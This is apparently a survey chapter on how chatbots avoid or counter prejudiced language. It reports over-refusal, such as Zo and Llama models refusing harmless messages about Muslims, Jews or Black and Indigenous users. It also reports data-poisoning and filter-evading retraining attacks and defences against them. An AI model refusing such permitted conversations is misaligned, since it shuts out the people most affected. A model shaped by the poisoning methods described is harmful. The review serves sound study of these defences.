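Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a method gives nobody any reason to misreport, then with *k* raters its worst-case result is at least *k* times worse than the best possible one. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which says that such a method must either let one fixed person decide or choose between two fixed options. Using the median avoids this limit only under further assumptions, and it leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It also requires many ratings from each person, whereas most BlenderBot 3 users never rated anything. And the median would ignore the two strong scores whether they came from resentful users or from immigrants hurt by a reply that the other eight raters found harmless.

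Capping the size of each person's effect on the weights may give little protection, because many small changes in the same direction can still add up. *FedLNS* (2026) tested defences in federated training, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the changes. When the share of hostile participants rose from none to 40%, a GPT model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, increased by 48% with a cap on the size of each change, 28% with plain averaging, 18% with a median and 3% with the paper's own method. The test measured perplexity rather than toxicity, and used one model and one collection of text, but it is a reason not to assume that a cap will help.

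Equal numbers of ratings don't guarantee equal influence either. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated a developer who decides which people judge which replies, using real safety judgements from 104 people. Each person contributed exactly three. In one test, the developer used people's past judgements to pick those most likely to call each reply unsafe. The resulting model flagged 72% of new replies as unsafe, compared with 16% when past judgements played no part in the choice, although nobody gave false judgements. The effect varied greatly, and on another split of the same data the rates were 5% and 0%.

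Chatbot users choose which replies to rate. Even with a cap of ten ratings each, a prejudiced user who uses all ten on the chatbot's objections to prejudiced remarks would have more influence over those objections than a helpful user who rates ten recipes. Liu and colleagues found that making some assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements reduced the steering in a task about road hazards. A chatbot's developer could do something similar by asking randomly chosen users, as well as the person in the conversation, to rate some of the objections.

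### Dissent that looks like hostility

All of these methods treat unusual ratings as a warning sign, but people with minority views also give unusual ratings. *Vision Paper* (2026) describes a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both could push a model's weights in the same direction, and the paper states that no existing method can tell them apart. It suggests comparing everyone's updates with those of a few trusted participants, but says this would only make attacks harder, not prevent them. This approach also lets whoever picks the trusted participants decide which views look normal.

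Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested common spam filters on two surveys that included known spammers, people who had failed quality checks. One survey asked 123 people, 19 of them (15%) spammers, to judge whether chatbot conversations were harmful. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of the spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of the raters worked best, though it left most of the spammers in that survey. Removing more moved the average judgement away from that of the genuine raters.

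Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. Those who did stand out tended to give the same answer every time, like the users in SafetyMix who mark everything safe, whereas many filters are designed to catch random answers. Together with SafetyMix, these findings suggest that a developer should remove all of a user's messages only when the evidence against that user is strong, and otherwise discard individual messages.

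Some newer methods allow for groups with different views. *NUTMEG* (2025) models a majority and a minority that may each have their own correct answer, and in simulations it could usually tell real disagreement from spam. It was still less accurate for the minority, partly because too few of its members had judged some of the items. A chatbot used mostly by one group would have the same difficulty learning from smaller groups.

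### Replacing bad replies

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't need to identify users, so it suits anonymous visitors who send one message and leave. It works on context-response pairs, like those in conversation retraining. To find toxic pairs, it shows the conversation to an existing safety-trained model and asks whether it would be safe to continue, yes or no. It flags the pair if the model is more likely to answer "no" than "yes".

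Optimus then replaces the flagged response with either a canned reply or a new one that a safety-trained model writes to suit the conversation. The developer trains the chatbot on the repaired data, then on pairs of each replacement and the toxic response it replaced, which makes the replacement more probable and the toxic response less so.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 with two kinds of toxic training data. One contained abuse, insults and hate speech, and made up 30% of the training set. The other made up 10% and contained responses that are harder to recognize as toxic without context, such as agreement with a toxic remark or a biased opinion about a group. The table shows how often the chatbot's replies to toxic messages were toxic. Where there are two figures, the first is for canned replacements and the second for tailored ones.

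| Training data and defence | Abusive responses | Harder-to-spot responses |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic data | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged pairs deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged responses replaced | 0.9% / 7.1% | 6.5% / 7.6% |
| Replaced, with training on pairs | 0.2% / 1.2% | 3.0% / 3.2% |

Deletion left most of the harm in place, because the toxic responses that the classifier missed were enough to teach the chatbot to be toxic. Replacement worked far better, probably because it gave the chatbot many examples of good answers to toxic messages. The true rates are all likely higher, since the classifier that counted toxic replies caught only about 60% of them in testing. Cheruvu and colleagues also tested Optimus against the retraining attack that Weeks and colleagues had designed to get past filters. The rate of toxic replies to toxic messages fell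 from 54.8% to 0.6%, compared with 18.1% for the earlier study's filter.

The paper concludes that Optimus tolerates extremely biased classifiers, but in its own results, 46% of the chatbot's replies were still toxic when the classifier caught only 15% of the responses that agreed with toxic remarks. These misses matter because a chatbot designed to counter toxic language most needs to avoid agreeing with it.

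### Dialects and mentions of minority groups

Nearly every method here relies on a classifier to judge what is toxic, and classifiers make more mistakes about some people than others. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard American English. A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and found the same kind of bias in each. Annotators are part of the cause. According to the review, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

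Removing whole users can magnify a classifier's bias. Suppose a classifier wrongly disputes 10% of the labels that helpers give to messages in standard English and 20% of those they give to messages in a dialect. A developer removes anyone with more than two disputed labels out of ten. If the mistakes are independent, the developer removes about 7% of the helpers who write standard English and 32% of those who write the dialect. The classifier's error rate is twice as high for the dialect, but the removal rate is more than four times as high. Looking at a user's whole history averages out random mistakes, but not systematic ones, which accumulate with every message.

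Mentioning a minority group can be enough to trigger a false alarm. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of the three models shown flagged someone for writing that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters and three safety classifiers on sentences from the web in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other two safety classifiers and a list of sexual terms showed similar gaps. A list of slurs showed the reverse because it contained no words specific to transgender people.

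Two students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept about 90% of those the systems flagged. This figure doesn't give the error rate for ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Despite their strictness, the systems also often missed explicit hate speech.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt, explain some of the gaps. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two common slurs at high rates. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But eight of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, and the gap in false alarms mostly disappeared when the researchers compared identical wording.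 This suggests the model was reacting to the words more than to the group, which may make the fault easier to find and correct, although users lose their messages whichever the cause.

The same paper reports mistakes in classifying counterspeech, which often quotes the language it condemns. A filter that makes these mistakes could remove helpers who object to a slur along with the people who used it, and a countering design would then lose some of its best examples. If Optimus wrongly flagged a gay user's harmless message, it would instead replace the chatbot's normal response with a canned reply and then train the chatbot to prefer that reply.

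Bad filtering harms speakers of African American English more than other users, but so does leaving the data unfiltered. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) found that a small amount of toxic training data made Llama models' replies to messages in African American English significantly more toxic, but had comparatively little effect on replies to standard English. The effect was stronger in larger models.

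The bias can also build up from one stage of training to the next. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. It also cites findings that reward models tend to score the dialect lower. If a learning chatbot then excludes the dialect's speakers from its retraining data, it loses one of its few remaining chances to learn how they write. Developers could check for this by comparing how often they remove helpers who use each dialect, since overall accuracy would hide the difference.

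### Recognising toxicity after deleting it

Thoroughly deleting toxic messages may remove the examples that would teach a chatbot to recognise prejudice. Most of the evidence concerns models' original training. Stranisci and colleagues cite a finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text reduced unsafe output but also lowered benchmark scores. Li, Chen and colleagues also found that detoxification worked best on models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text. Neither result shows how much a deployed chatbot would lose if its developer deleted toxic messages at each retraining.

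Wrongly deleting messages probably harms safety classifiers more, because unsafe messages are rare. Only a tenth of the messages in SafetyMix's source collection were unsafe. At that rate, a training set of 200 would contain about 20 unsafe messages, and wrongly deleting five of them would remove a quarter of the unsafe examples.

Developers can avoid much of this loss by keeping toxic messages for some purposes. A message that the chatbot should never imitate can still train the safety classifier if it is labeled correctly, and Optimus uses the toxic response as the worse one in a pair. Someone other than the message's author needs to check the label, and if the message is in a dialect, the checker should speak that dialect.

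## Avoiding prejudiced language with blocklists, classifiers and canned replies

Cleaning the training data changes what a chatbot says after its next update, but a user who types something prejudiced will get a reply within seconds. An avoidance design usually produces that reply using some combination of a word list, a safety classifier and canned replies.

### From the user's message to the canned reply

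A blocklist is a list of words and word fragments that the developer wants to keep out of conversations. Software compares the user's message with the list and, if anything matches, sends a canned reply without consulting the model. Blocklists are easy to run and inspect, and they reliably stop the exact strings on them, but they don't account for meaning. The remark that landlords should never rent to immigrants gets through because every word in it is ordinary. If an immigrant quotes a slur that a landlord shouted at them and asks what to do, the blocklist stops the message.

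Messages that pass the blocklist go to a safety classifier. Because it has learned from labelled examples, the classifier may recognise the landlord remark as prejudiced, and a good one will let the tenant's question through. Classifiers tend to miss kinds of prejudice that were rare in their examples, and they make the same mistakes about dialects and minority groups that distort the selection of training data.

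The model then drafts a reply, and the software checks the draft before the user sees it. This second check can catch an offensive answer to an innocent question, which checking the user's message can't. But the classifier needs both the user's message and the draft. If the model answers the landlord remark with "I know, right?", a classifier given only the reply won't flag it.

Unsafe drafts are rare, so even a fairly accurate classifier can block more harmless drafts than unsafe ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts are unsafe, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It blocks 90 unsafe drafts and 198 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the canned replies replace a harmless draft. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more unsafe drafts through.

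The company writes canned replies in advance, so they won't contain new insults. But they can't respond to what the user said, so the prejudiced user and the insulted tenant may get the same reply. Users tend to rate flat refusals poorly, and some critics regard silence about prejudice as complicity.

Prejudice still gets past the safeguards of large companies. Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, gave overtly racist answers about being alone with certain groups of people. A question on that subject can be asked without any blocklisted word.

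### Blocklists and talk about race

Developers of other Twitter bots could not believe that Microsoft had apparently launched Tay without a blocklist. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes this reaction and argues that the developers had too much faith in blocklists.

Wordfilter, a public blocklist for Twitter bots, discards a draft if any part of any word matches an entry. Matching fragments catches plurals and compounds of a slur, but also innocent words that contain one. The filter's creator, Kazemi, was "willing to lose a few words like 'homogenous' and 'Pakistan'" to avoid missing slurs. A joke bot is hardly affected by losing "homogenous", but a general chatbot that loses "Pakistan" can't name the country, even to people who live there or whose families came from there.

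Matching only whole words would let "Pakistan" through but make the filter easier to evade. Chatroom moderators had trouble with both false matches and evasion in the early 2000s, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. Their software put asterisks in the middle of "embarrassing", while people who wanted to swear got around it by replacing letters with symbols.

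Schlesinger and colleagues' main objection is that even a list that matched slurs perfectly would also block harmless uses of them. Whether a word demeans someone depends on who says it and to whom. They quote the writer Gloria Naylor, who recalled Black people in her grandmother's living room using the n-word among themselves and stripping it of its power to degrade. Racist talk is also only a small part of talk about race, which includes history, music and what parents tell their children about being a person of colour in America. A blocklist removes its words from all of these conversations.

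A reply can also be disrespectful without containing any blocklisted word. In September 2017, the researchers discussed music with Zo, the chatbot that Microsoft released after Tay. They mentioned A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked Zo to look it up. When they asked, with a typing error, what Zo thought of the group, it answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from a different part of North America. The researchers suspect that the software had linked the band's name to a category and picked another member of it, treating Indigenous nations as interchangeable, though one odd answer to a mistyped question is weak evidence for this. They also noticed that Zo recognised many white, male electronic bands but had trouble recognising the names of Black hip-hop artists, which suggests gaps in its data.

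Schlesinger and colleagues propose training chatbots on many kinds of conversation about race, including ones in which somebody challenges a racist remark. They say companies would have to treat the people who collect these conversations fairly. They also suggest replacing the all-purpose chatbot with several specialised ones that hand a conversation over when it leaves their area. They argue from examples and don't measure how much better such chatbots would be, but they identify a problem that counting blocked slurs would miss.

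### Zo

Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, nine months after Tay, at first on only one messaging app (Fortune, 2016). Zo had the persona of a teenage girl. Microsoft responded to Tay by making Zo refuse to talk about politics or racism (BloombergQuint, *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*).

A Quartz reporter tested Zo on and off for over a year, until July 2018. Zo responded sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes" and asked what had happened, but it answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" with "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion" or another canned brush-off. It also brushed off a remark that a song had played at the user's bar mitzvah, but chatted normally about having church on Sunday. A trigger word set off these replies regardless of the rest of the message. If the user kept pressing the subject, Zo left the conversation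 with "like im better than u bye."

Quartz observed that nearly all the forbidden subjects matched those Tay's attackers had used. That would explain the pattern without any hostility at Microsoft. Attackers had written about Jews and Muslims, so related words became triggers, and the people most likely to use those words innocently were Jews and Muslims themselves. The reporter compared only a handful of phrases, and not systematically, but the pairs differ so little that the cause is fairly clear.

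Microsoft told Quartz that Zo was "guiding users on topics she can better engage on" and that it was still refining the limits, but declined to explain Zo's reaction to "bar mitzvah". Soon after Quartz asked for comment, Zo's reactions to a few terms became somewhat milder. When someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, it now tried to change the subject, though it still eventually left the conversation.

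These restrictions didn't keep Zo from saying offensive things. In July 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a reporter, who had asked about healthcare. It also offered a view on Osama bin Laden's capture when sent only his name. A filter on users' messages wouldn't have blocked a question about healthcare, but a filter on Zo's replies could have blocked the answer. So either Microsoft wasn't checking replies against a blocklist, or "Quran" wasn't on it.

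Microsoft said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so hostile users don't seem to explain the remark. It may have come from the public conversations and some private chats that the company had used to create Zo's personality, much as Lee Luda's remarks came from private messages. Microsoft called such replies rare, said it had acted to prevent them and kept Zo running until 2019.

Other companies at the time restricted what their chatbots learned instead of what people could talk about. Pandorabots let its bots remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything a user taught them before they could use it with other users. Its chief executive told Quartz that 4chan users had organised several attempts to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku and failed each time. Manual approval lets a Muslim user talk about being bullied, but it becomes expensive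 when a chatbot learns from millions of conversations.

### Training avoidance into BlenderBot

In 2023 Xu and colleagues used conversations from BlenderBot 3's public trial to improve its safety classifier and tried to train the model to avoid unsafe replies by itself.

They scored the classifier by its F1, which here has nothing to do with overlap in wording. It combines precision *P*, the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, with recall *R*, the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags:

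F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On data from the trial, F1 rose from 51.42 to 98.44 out of 100. An F1 of 98.44 requires both precision and recall to be at least about 97%.

The comparison favours the new classifier because the old one had been running during the trial, so any unsafe replies that reached users were ones it had already missed. The new one had also trained on labelled examples from the same trial. On three older collections of messages, the two classifiers scored almost the same. On a fourth, which crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier, F1 fell from 86.21 with the old classifier to 78.71 with the new one. This is a noticeable drop on the messages most like politely worded prejudice, although Xu and colleagues describe performance on the public collections as unaffected.

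To train the model itself, they used the new classifier to find unsafe replies in the logs. They kept the conversation before each one, replaced the reply with a canned request to talk about something else, and trained the model to give that answer. They call this "baked-in" safety, since the model should then change the subject without a separate filter.

They tried it on the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, after training that chatbot on replies the reward model had labelled good or bad. In the table, the "most adversarial" conversations are those in which the original classifier had flagged at least 5% of messages.

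| Further training | Safe replies, ordinary conversations | Safe replies, most adversarial conversations | Replies classed as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| One fixed canned reply | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Varied canned replies | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Varied canned replies, plus training against using them in safe conversations | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 100% | 99.8% | 88.8% |

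Training the model with a single canned reply made it safe but nearly useless. The reply followed so many different messages in the training data that the model learned to give it almost regardless of what the user wrote. The model changed the subject even in harmless conversations, so its quality score fell to 39.7%.

Varying the canned replies recovered most of the drop in the model's score. The software tied each reply to the conversation by inserting a name or topic from the user's last message into one of several templates, such as "Talking about … in this context seems to be a sensitive subject." The researchers then added examples of canned replies to safe conversations and used the Cringe loss to make such replies less likely. Trained on examples of when to change the subject and when not to, the model was almost always safe and scored as well as it had at the start.

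These safety figures should be read with some caution because the updated classifier both found the unsafe training examples and graded the results. A canned reply also counts as safe whatever the user said, so 99.6% doesn't mean the model handled 99.6% of the adversarial conversations well. The templates could also repeat Zo's mistake. If the software picked out "immigrants", it would give a mild, vague reply to the landlord remark and tell a tenant describing discrimination that immigrants were a sensitive subject. Training the model not to give canned replies in safe conversations could prevent this, but probably only if those conversations include plenty of harmless talk about immigrants and other groups.

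### Harmless messages that current models refuse

Developers now train most assistants to refuse or redirect by themselves, as Xu and colleagues did with BlenderBot, though many also run separate classifiers. Refusing a harmless message is called over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured it in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of them were small and a few years old.

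Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.61% of all harmless prompts in the collection. In one example, when a user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish, the related Llama 3 8B answered that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. A friendly sentence would have been enough, since the user hadn't asked for anything.

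Refusing more didn't reliably make a model safer. On a test of borderline requests, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and across the 21 models it had almost no correlation with how often they went along with harmful prompts (*r* = −0.032). Four of the models illustrate the range:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
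| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. A developer who adjusts one classifier's threshold must still trade one kind of mistake for the other, but the differences between models show that a careful developer can reduce both. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family behaved alike across generations, which they attribute to the developer's training choices.

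Models can also refuse because of who the user seems to be. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the open models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B refused more often when the user began by saying he was a Black man, even though the task was only to write a sentence in response to an opening taken from Wikipedia. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B about political topics on behalf of people with different biographies. It refused 43% of the time when the biography suggested an Indigenous person, and between 25% and 31% of the time for every other race. On Gaza, the refusal rate for Indigenous people was 72%.

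In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), the same model answered a survey about abortion stigma as 627 different personas. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 8.1% of the White personas, 13.1% of the Hispanic ones and 75.0% of those whose race was given as "Other". Age, education and religion also mattered, so race may not account for the whole gap. One stated reason for refusing was that the answer options stigmatised people who had had abortions, although the survey was meant to measure that stigma. Like Zo, the model refused most often to discuss a harm when speaking for the people most likely to have suffered it.

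These figures for particular groups all come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the assistants most people use now. Anthropic reports much lower rates for its large models. It said Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, the company's figure for wrongly refused requests was 0.23%, mostly on subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

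Topic bans like Zo's therefore seem to have become rare in at least one leading family of assistants. An overall rate can still hide a problem with one group, as Llama's figures for prompts about Jewish people show. Models also refuse harmful requests unevenly across groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among religious groups, models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. A developer who saw only the high rates for Jews and Muslims might conclude that the model was oversensitive about those groups, but it could equally be protecting Taoists too little.

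### How assistants word a refusal

Zo's brush-offs were rude, and BlenderBot's canned reply was polite but uninformative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how newer models refuse by sending 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. The models complied fully or partly with 21% of the requests and declined 77% in their own words. A separate filter blocked the other 2%, and the model wrote no reply.

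The researchers sorted the refusals by the reason given, using another model as the judge after checking it against 100 examples that people had labelled:

| Reason for refusing | An invented example | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "That would demean people for where they were born." | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow that." | 6% |
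| Capacity | "I don't have the tools to do that." | 1% |

Models differed widely in whether and how they explained their refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

About 90% of refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can". In 55% the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it supplied something safer, such as general information. BlenderBot's canned reply also suggested changing the subject, but it left the user to think of a new one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%.

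Li and colleagues worry that firm moral refusals without softening may shame or provoke people. They studied only the wording, not users' reactions, so this is a reasonable guess. Their prompts also included requests about self-harm, and a moral judgement could hurt someone making such a request more than someone asking for racist jokes.

Some companies pass flagged requests on certain subjects to another model instead of refusing them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers it and the user is told. Anthropic doesn't describe using this for prejudice, but a chatbot could similarly pass a flagged message to a model better trained to talk about race, much as Schlesinger and colleagues suggested in 2018.

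A refusal that calls a request demeaning is close to an objection, so the distinction between avoidance and countering has become less clear for requests. The landlord remark is harder to classify because it doesn't request anything. A model could reply with tips on choosing tenants, without refusing or objecting, and a test built from harmful requests would not detect that failure.

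## How a chatbot is made to object to prejudiced language

When a user says that landlords should never rent to immigrants, a chatbot designed to counter prejudice must recognize it in the remark, work out whether the user means it, choose a way to object, write the reply and deal with the user's answer. Today's assistants usually do all of this with one language model, but each step can still fail separately.

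### Noticing the prejudice and working out who holds it

The landlord remark is prejudiced because it blames a whole group for damage that some tenants do, and proposes to treat everyone in the group worse. To notice this, the model has to work out what the sentence implies. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) cites Ashida and Komachi's finding that early GPT models, from GPT-3 onwards, wrote convincing, informative replies to hate speech but often struggled when the hatred was implicit.

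Newer models can still miss prejudice in languages other than English. In March 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked four assistants whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a term of abuse in Persian. According to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*, the assistants treated this as a political science question when replying in Persian and rarely mentioned antisemitism. Gemini politely answered that analysts usually explain what states do by their interests and military strategy, and did not address the insult.

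The chatbot must distinguish users who hold a prejudiced view from those who are quoting it or asking about it. A landlord may type a prejudiced remark as advice, a tenant may quote the same remark after hearing it at a viewing, and a student may ask why people believe it. An objection is appropriate for the landlord, but it would insult the tenant and leave the student's question unanswered.

The chatbot often can't be sure, so a developer has to decide how sure is sure enough. Let *p* be the probability that the user endorses the remark, *b* the good done by objecting to someone who does, and *c* the harm done by objecting to someone who doesn't. Objecting is better than letting the remark pass if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

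*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrongful objection does three times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the chatbot should object only when *p* is above 75%. Asking "Is that your own view, or something you heard?" does little harm if the guess is wrong, so it makes sense at lower probabilities. Developers normally set the threshold indirectly, through the training examples they choose, rather than writing down a rule.

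### Strategies for objecting

Researchers sort counterspeech by the strategy it uses. The main ones are correcting a false claim with facts, showing empathy for the speaker or the group, asking a question that makes the speaker examine the claim, appealing to a norm such as judging people by their own conduct, and naming the harm that the remark does. Here are three possible replies to the landlord remark:

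| Strategy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Facts | "Country of birth tells you very little about how someone will treat a flat. A reference from their last landlord tells you more." |
| Empathy and a question | "It sounds as though you've had an expensive time with a tenant. What happened?" |
| Naming the harm | "If every landlord did that, a family with steady pay and good references would still have nowhere to live." |

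The factual reply depends on the model getting its facts right. The sympathetic question is the gentlest, but it contains no objection, so the remark goes unchallenged if the user leaves at that point. Naming the harm makes the objection clear, but it is the most likely of the three to sound like an accusation.

Suppose a landlord defends a prejudiced remark about immigrants by saying that a cousin's immigrant tenants wrecked a flat. The chatbot can accept the story and still reject the conclusion, since one bad tenancy is no evidence about millions of other people. Models tend to start agreeing when users push back like this, so a developer needs training examples in which the conversation continues after the chatbot's first objection.

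### Collections of counterspeech

CONAN, which Chung and colleagues released in 2019, is the best-known collection of expert-written replies to hateful messages. Staff and volunteers of anti-hate organisations in Britain, France and Italy answered anti-Muslim messages in their own languages. This produced about 4,000 message-reply pairs, which the researchers expanded to nearly 15,000 by translating and paraphrasing.

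Writing this way is slow, and CONAN covered only one target group. Its successor, MultiCONAN (also called MT-CONAN), has 5,003 English pairs about several groups. A model drafted the pairs, and workers from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) corrected them. Another descendant, IntentCONANv2, gives several answers to the same hateful message, with different aims: to inform, to question, to denounce or to be positive. A developer can use it to train a model that takes the chosen strategy, *s*, as an input, so that the probability of a reply becomes *p(r | c, s, w)*.

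A chatbot can't learn how to respond when a user pushes back from examples that pair one hateful message with one reply. Bonaldi and colleagues therefore built DialoCONAN (2022), a set of just over 3,000 fictional dialogues between a hateful speaker and an NGO worker, averaging between five and six messages each. Software generated or assembled much of the text, and trained annotators edited it.

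ProsocialDialog (Kim and colleagues, 2022) is much larger, with about 58,000 dialogues and 331,000 messages, and broader, since it covers unethical and unsafe behaviour as well as prejudice. The researchers took descriptions of questionable behaviour and biased posts from existing collections. GPT-3 then generated the messages of the person with the problematic view, and crowdworkers wrote the replies. The workers based each reply on a "rule of thumb", a short norm in plain words. For the landlord remark, it might be "You shouldn't judge people by where they were born." The collection has about 160,000 of these rules and labels for how much caution each problematic message calls for.

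Kim and colleagues used the data to train two models. Canary reads the conversation and produces a safety label and the relevant rules of thumb, and Prost writes a reply that takes them into account. Because the work is split this way, if the chatbot objects to something harmless, the developer can look at the rule and see whether the model misread the message or applied a bad norm. However, the norms are those of the crowdworkers who supplied them, and users in another country may not agree with them.

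Training on such collections works like conversation retraining, except that the response it makes more probable comes from someone who was trying to answer the prejudiced message well. The weakness is that the hateful speakers in the two dialogue collections were played by software or by people who didn't hold the views. Real users may push back with replies that neither GPT-3 nor an NGO worker would write.

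### How models' objections differ from people's

Recent studies mostly skip the special training and ask a general model to write counterspeech. In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared such counterspeech with replies that people had posted on their own initiative. They collected 853 offensive Twitter comments on news articles, each with one of these replies, and had models answer the same comments. The table shows the percentage of replies that used each strategy.

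| Strategy | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | 18.1 | 16.1 |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8 | 8.6 |
| Hostile language | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Positive tone | 12.9 | 20.2 |
| Denouncing | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| Presenting facts | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Asking a counter-question | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Expressing a bond with the speaker or group | 3.0 | 3.1 |

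Replies from people on Twitter were more often hostile than kind, and the opposite was true of the models' replies. The models also asked far fewer questions and warned more often. Small differences in the table mean little, because human annotators often disagreed about which strategy a reply used. The human replies came from ordinary Twitter users, many of them presumably angry, so the comparison doesn't show that models are more polite than trained counterspeakers.

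When annotators imagined that they had written the offensive comment, 77.4% found the models' replies more persuasive, but people who actually hold a prejudice may react differently. The models' replies resembled one another much more than the human replies did. Giving the models varied examples, a named strategy or the article's headline made their replies less repetitive. Repetition matters more for a chatbot than for a single Twitter user, because someone who makes several prejudiced remarks in one conversation would soon recognise the formula.

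Ngueajio and colleagues used trained counterspeakers as their comparison. They gave three models the 5,003 hateful messages in MultiCONAN and 2,000 tweets from HatEval, a collection of hate speech against women and immigrants. Each model answered once with no persona, once as an NGO worker, and once as a compassionate NGO worker. The table gives the average word count of replies to the MultiCONAN messages, which averaged only 13 words themselves.

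| Writer | No persona | NGO worker | Compassionate NGO worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real NGO workers | – | 25 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 72 | 89 | 101 |
| Command R7B | 65 | 93 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 106 | 122 |

Telling a model to act like an NGO worker made the length of its replies less like that of real workers' replies. The real workers' replies needed only about an eighth-grade reading level, while the models' generally needed a college-level one. The compassionate persona produced the longest replies but also the easiest to read. A hundred words in reply to one sentence can still feel like a lecture, however kind the wording, so a developer would do well to set a length limit along with the persona.

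The personas' effect on tone is harder to determine because the two classifiers used to measure it disagreed. One rated 84% of GPT-4o mini's compassionate replies to MultiCONAN as neutral, while the other rated 99% of them as positive. This disagreement is a reason to distrust claims about a chatbot's tone that rest on one automatic score.

The models almost never refused the task. Ngueajio and colleagues found refusals only from Command R7B on the HatEval tweets, at 0.9% with no persona and 0.1% or less with either persona. Sexist slurs triggered these refusals and sometimes led the model to answer as the woman under attack instead of writing counterspeech. The low rates don't measure how often an assistant would refuse to talk to a prejudiced user, because the researchers openly asked for help against hate speech, while the landlord in the example makes no request.

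### Whether models can judge an objection

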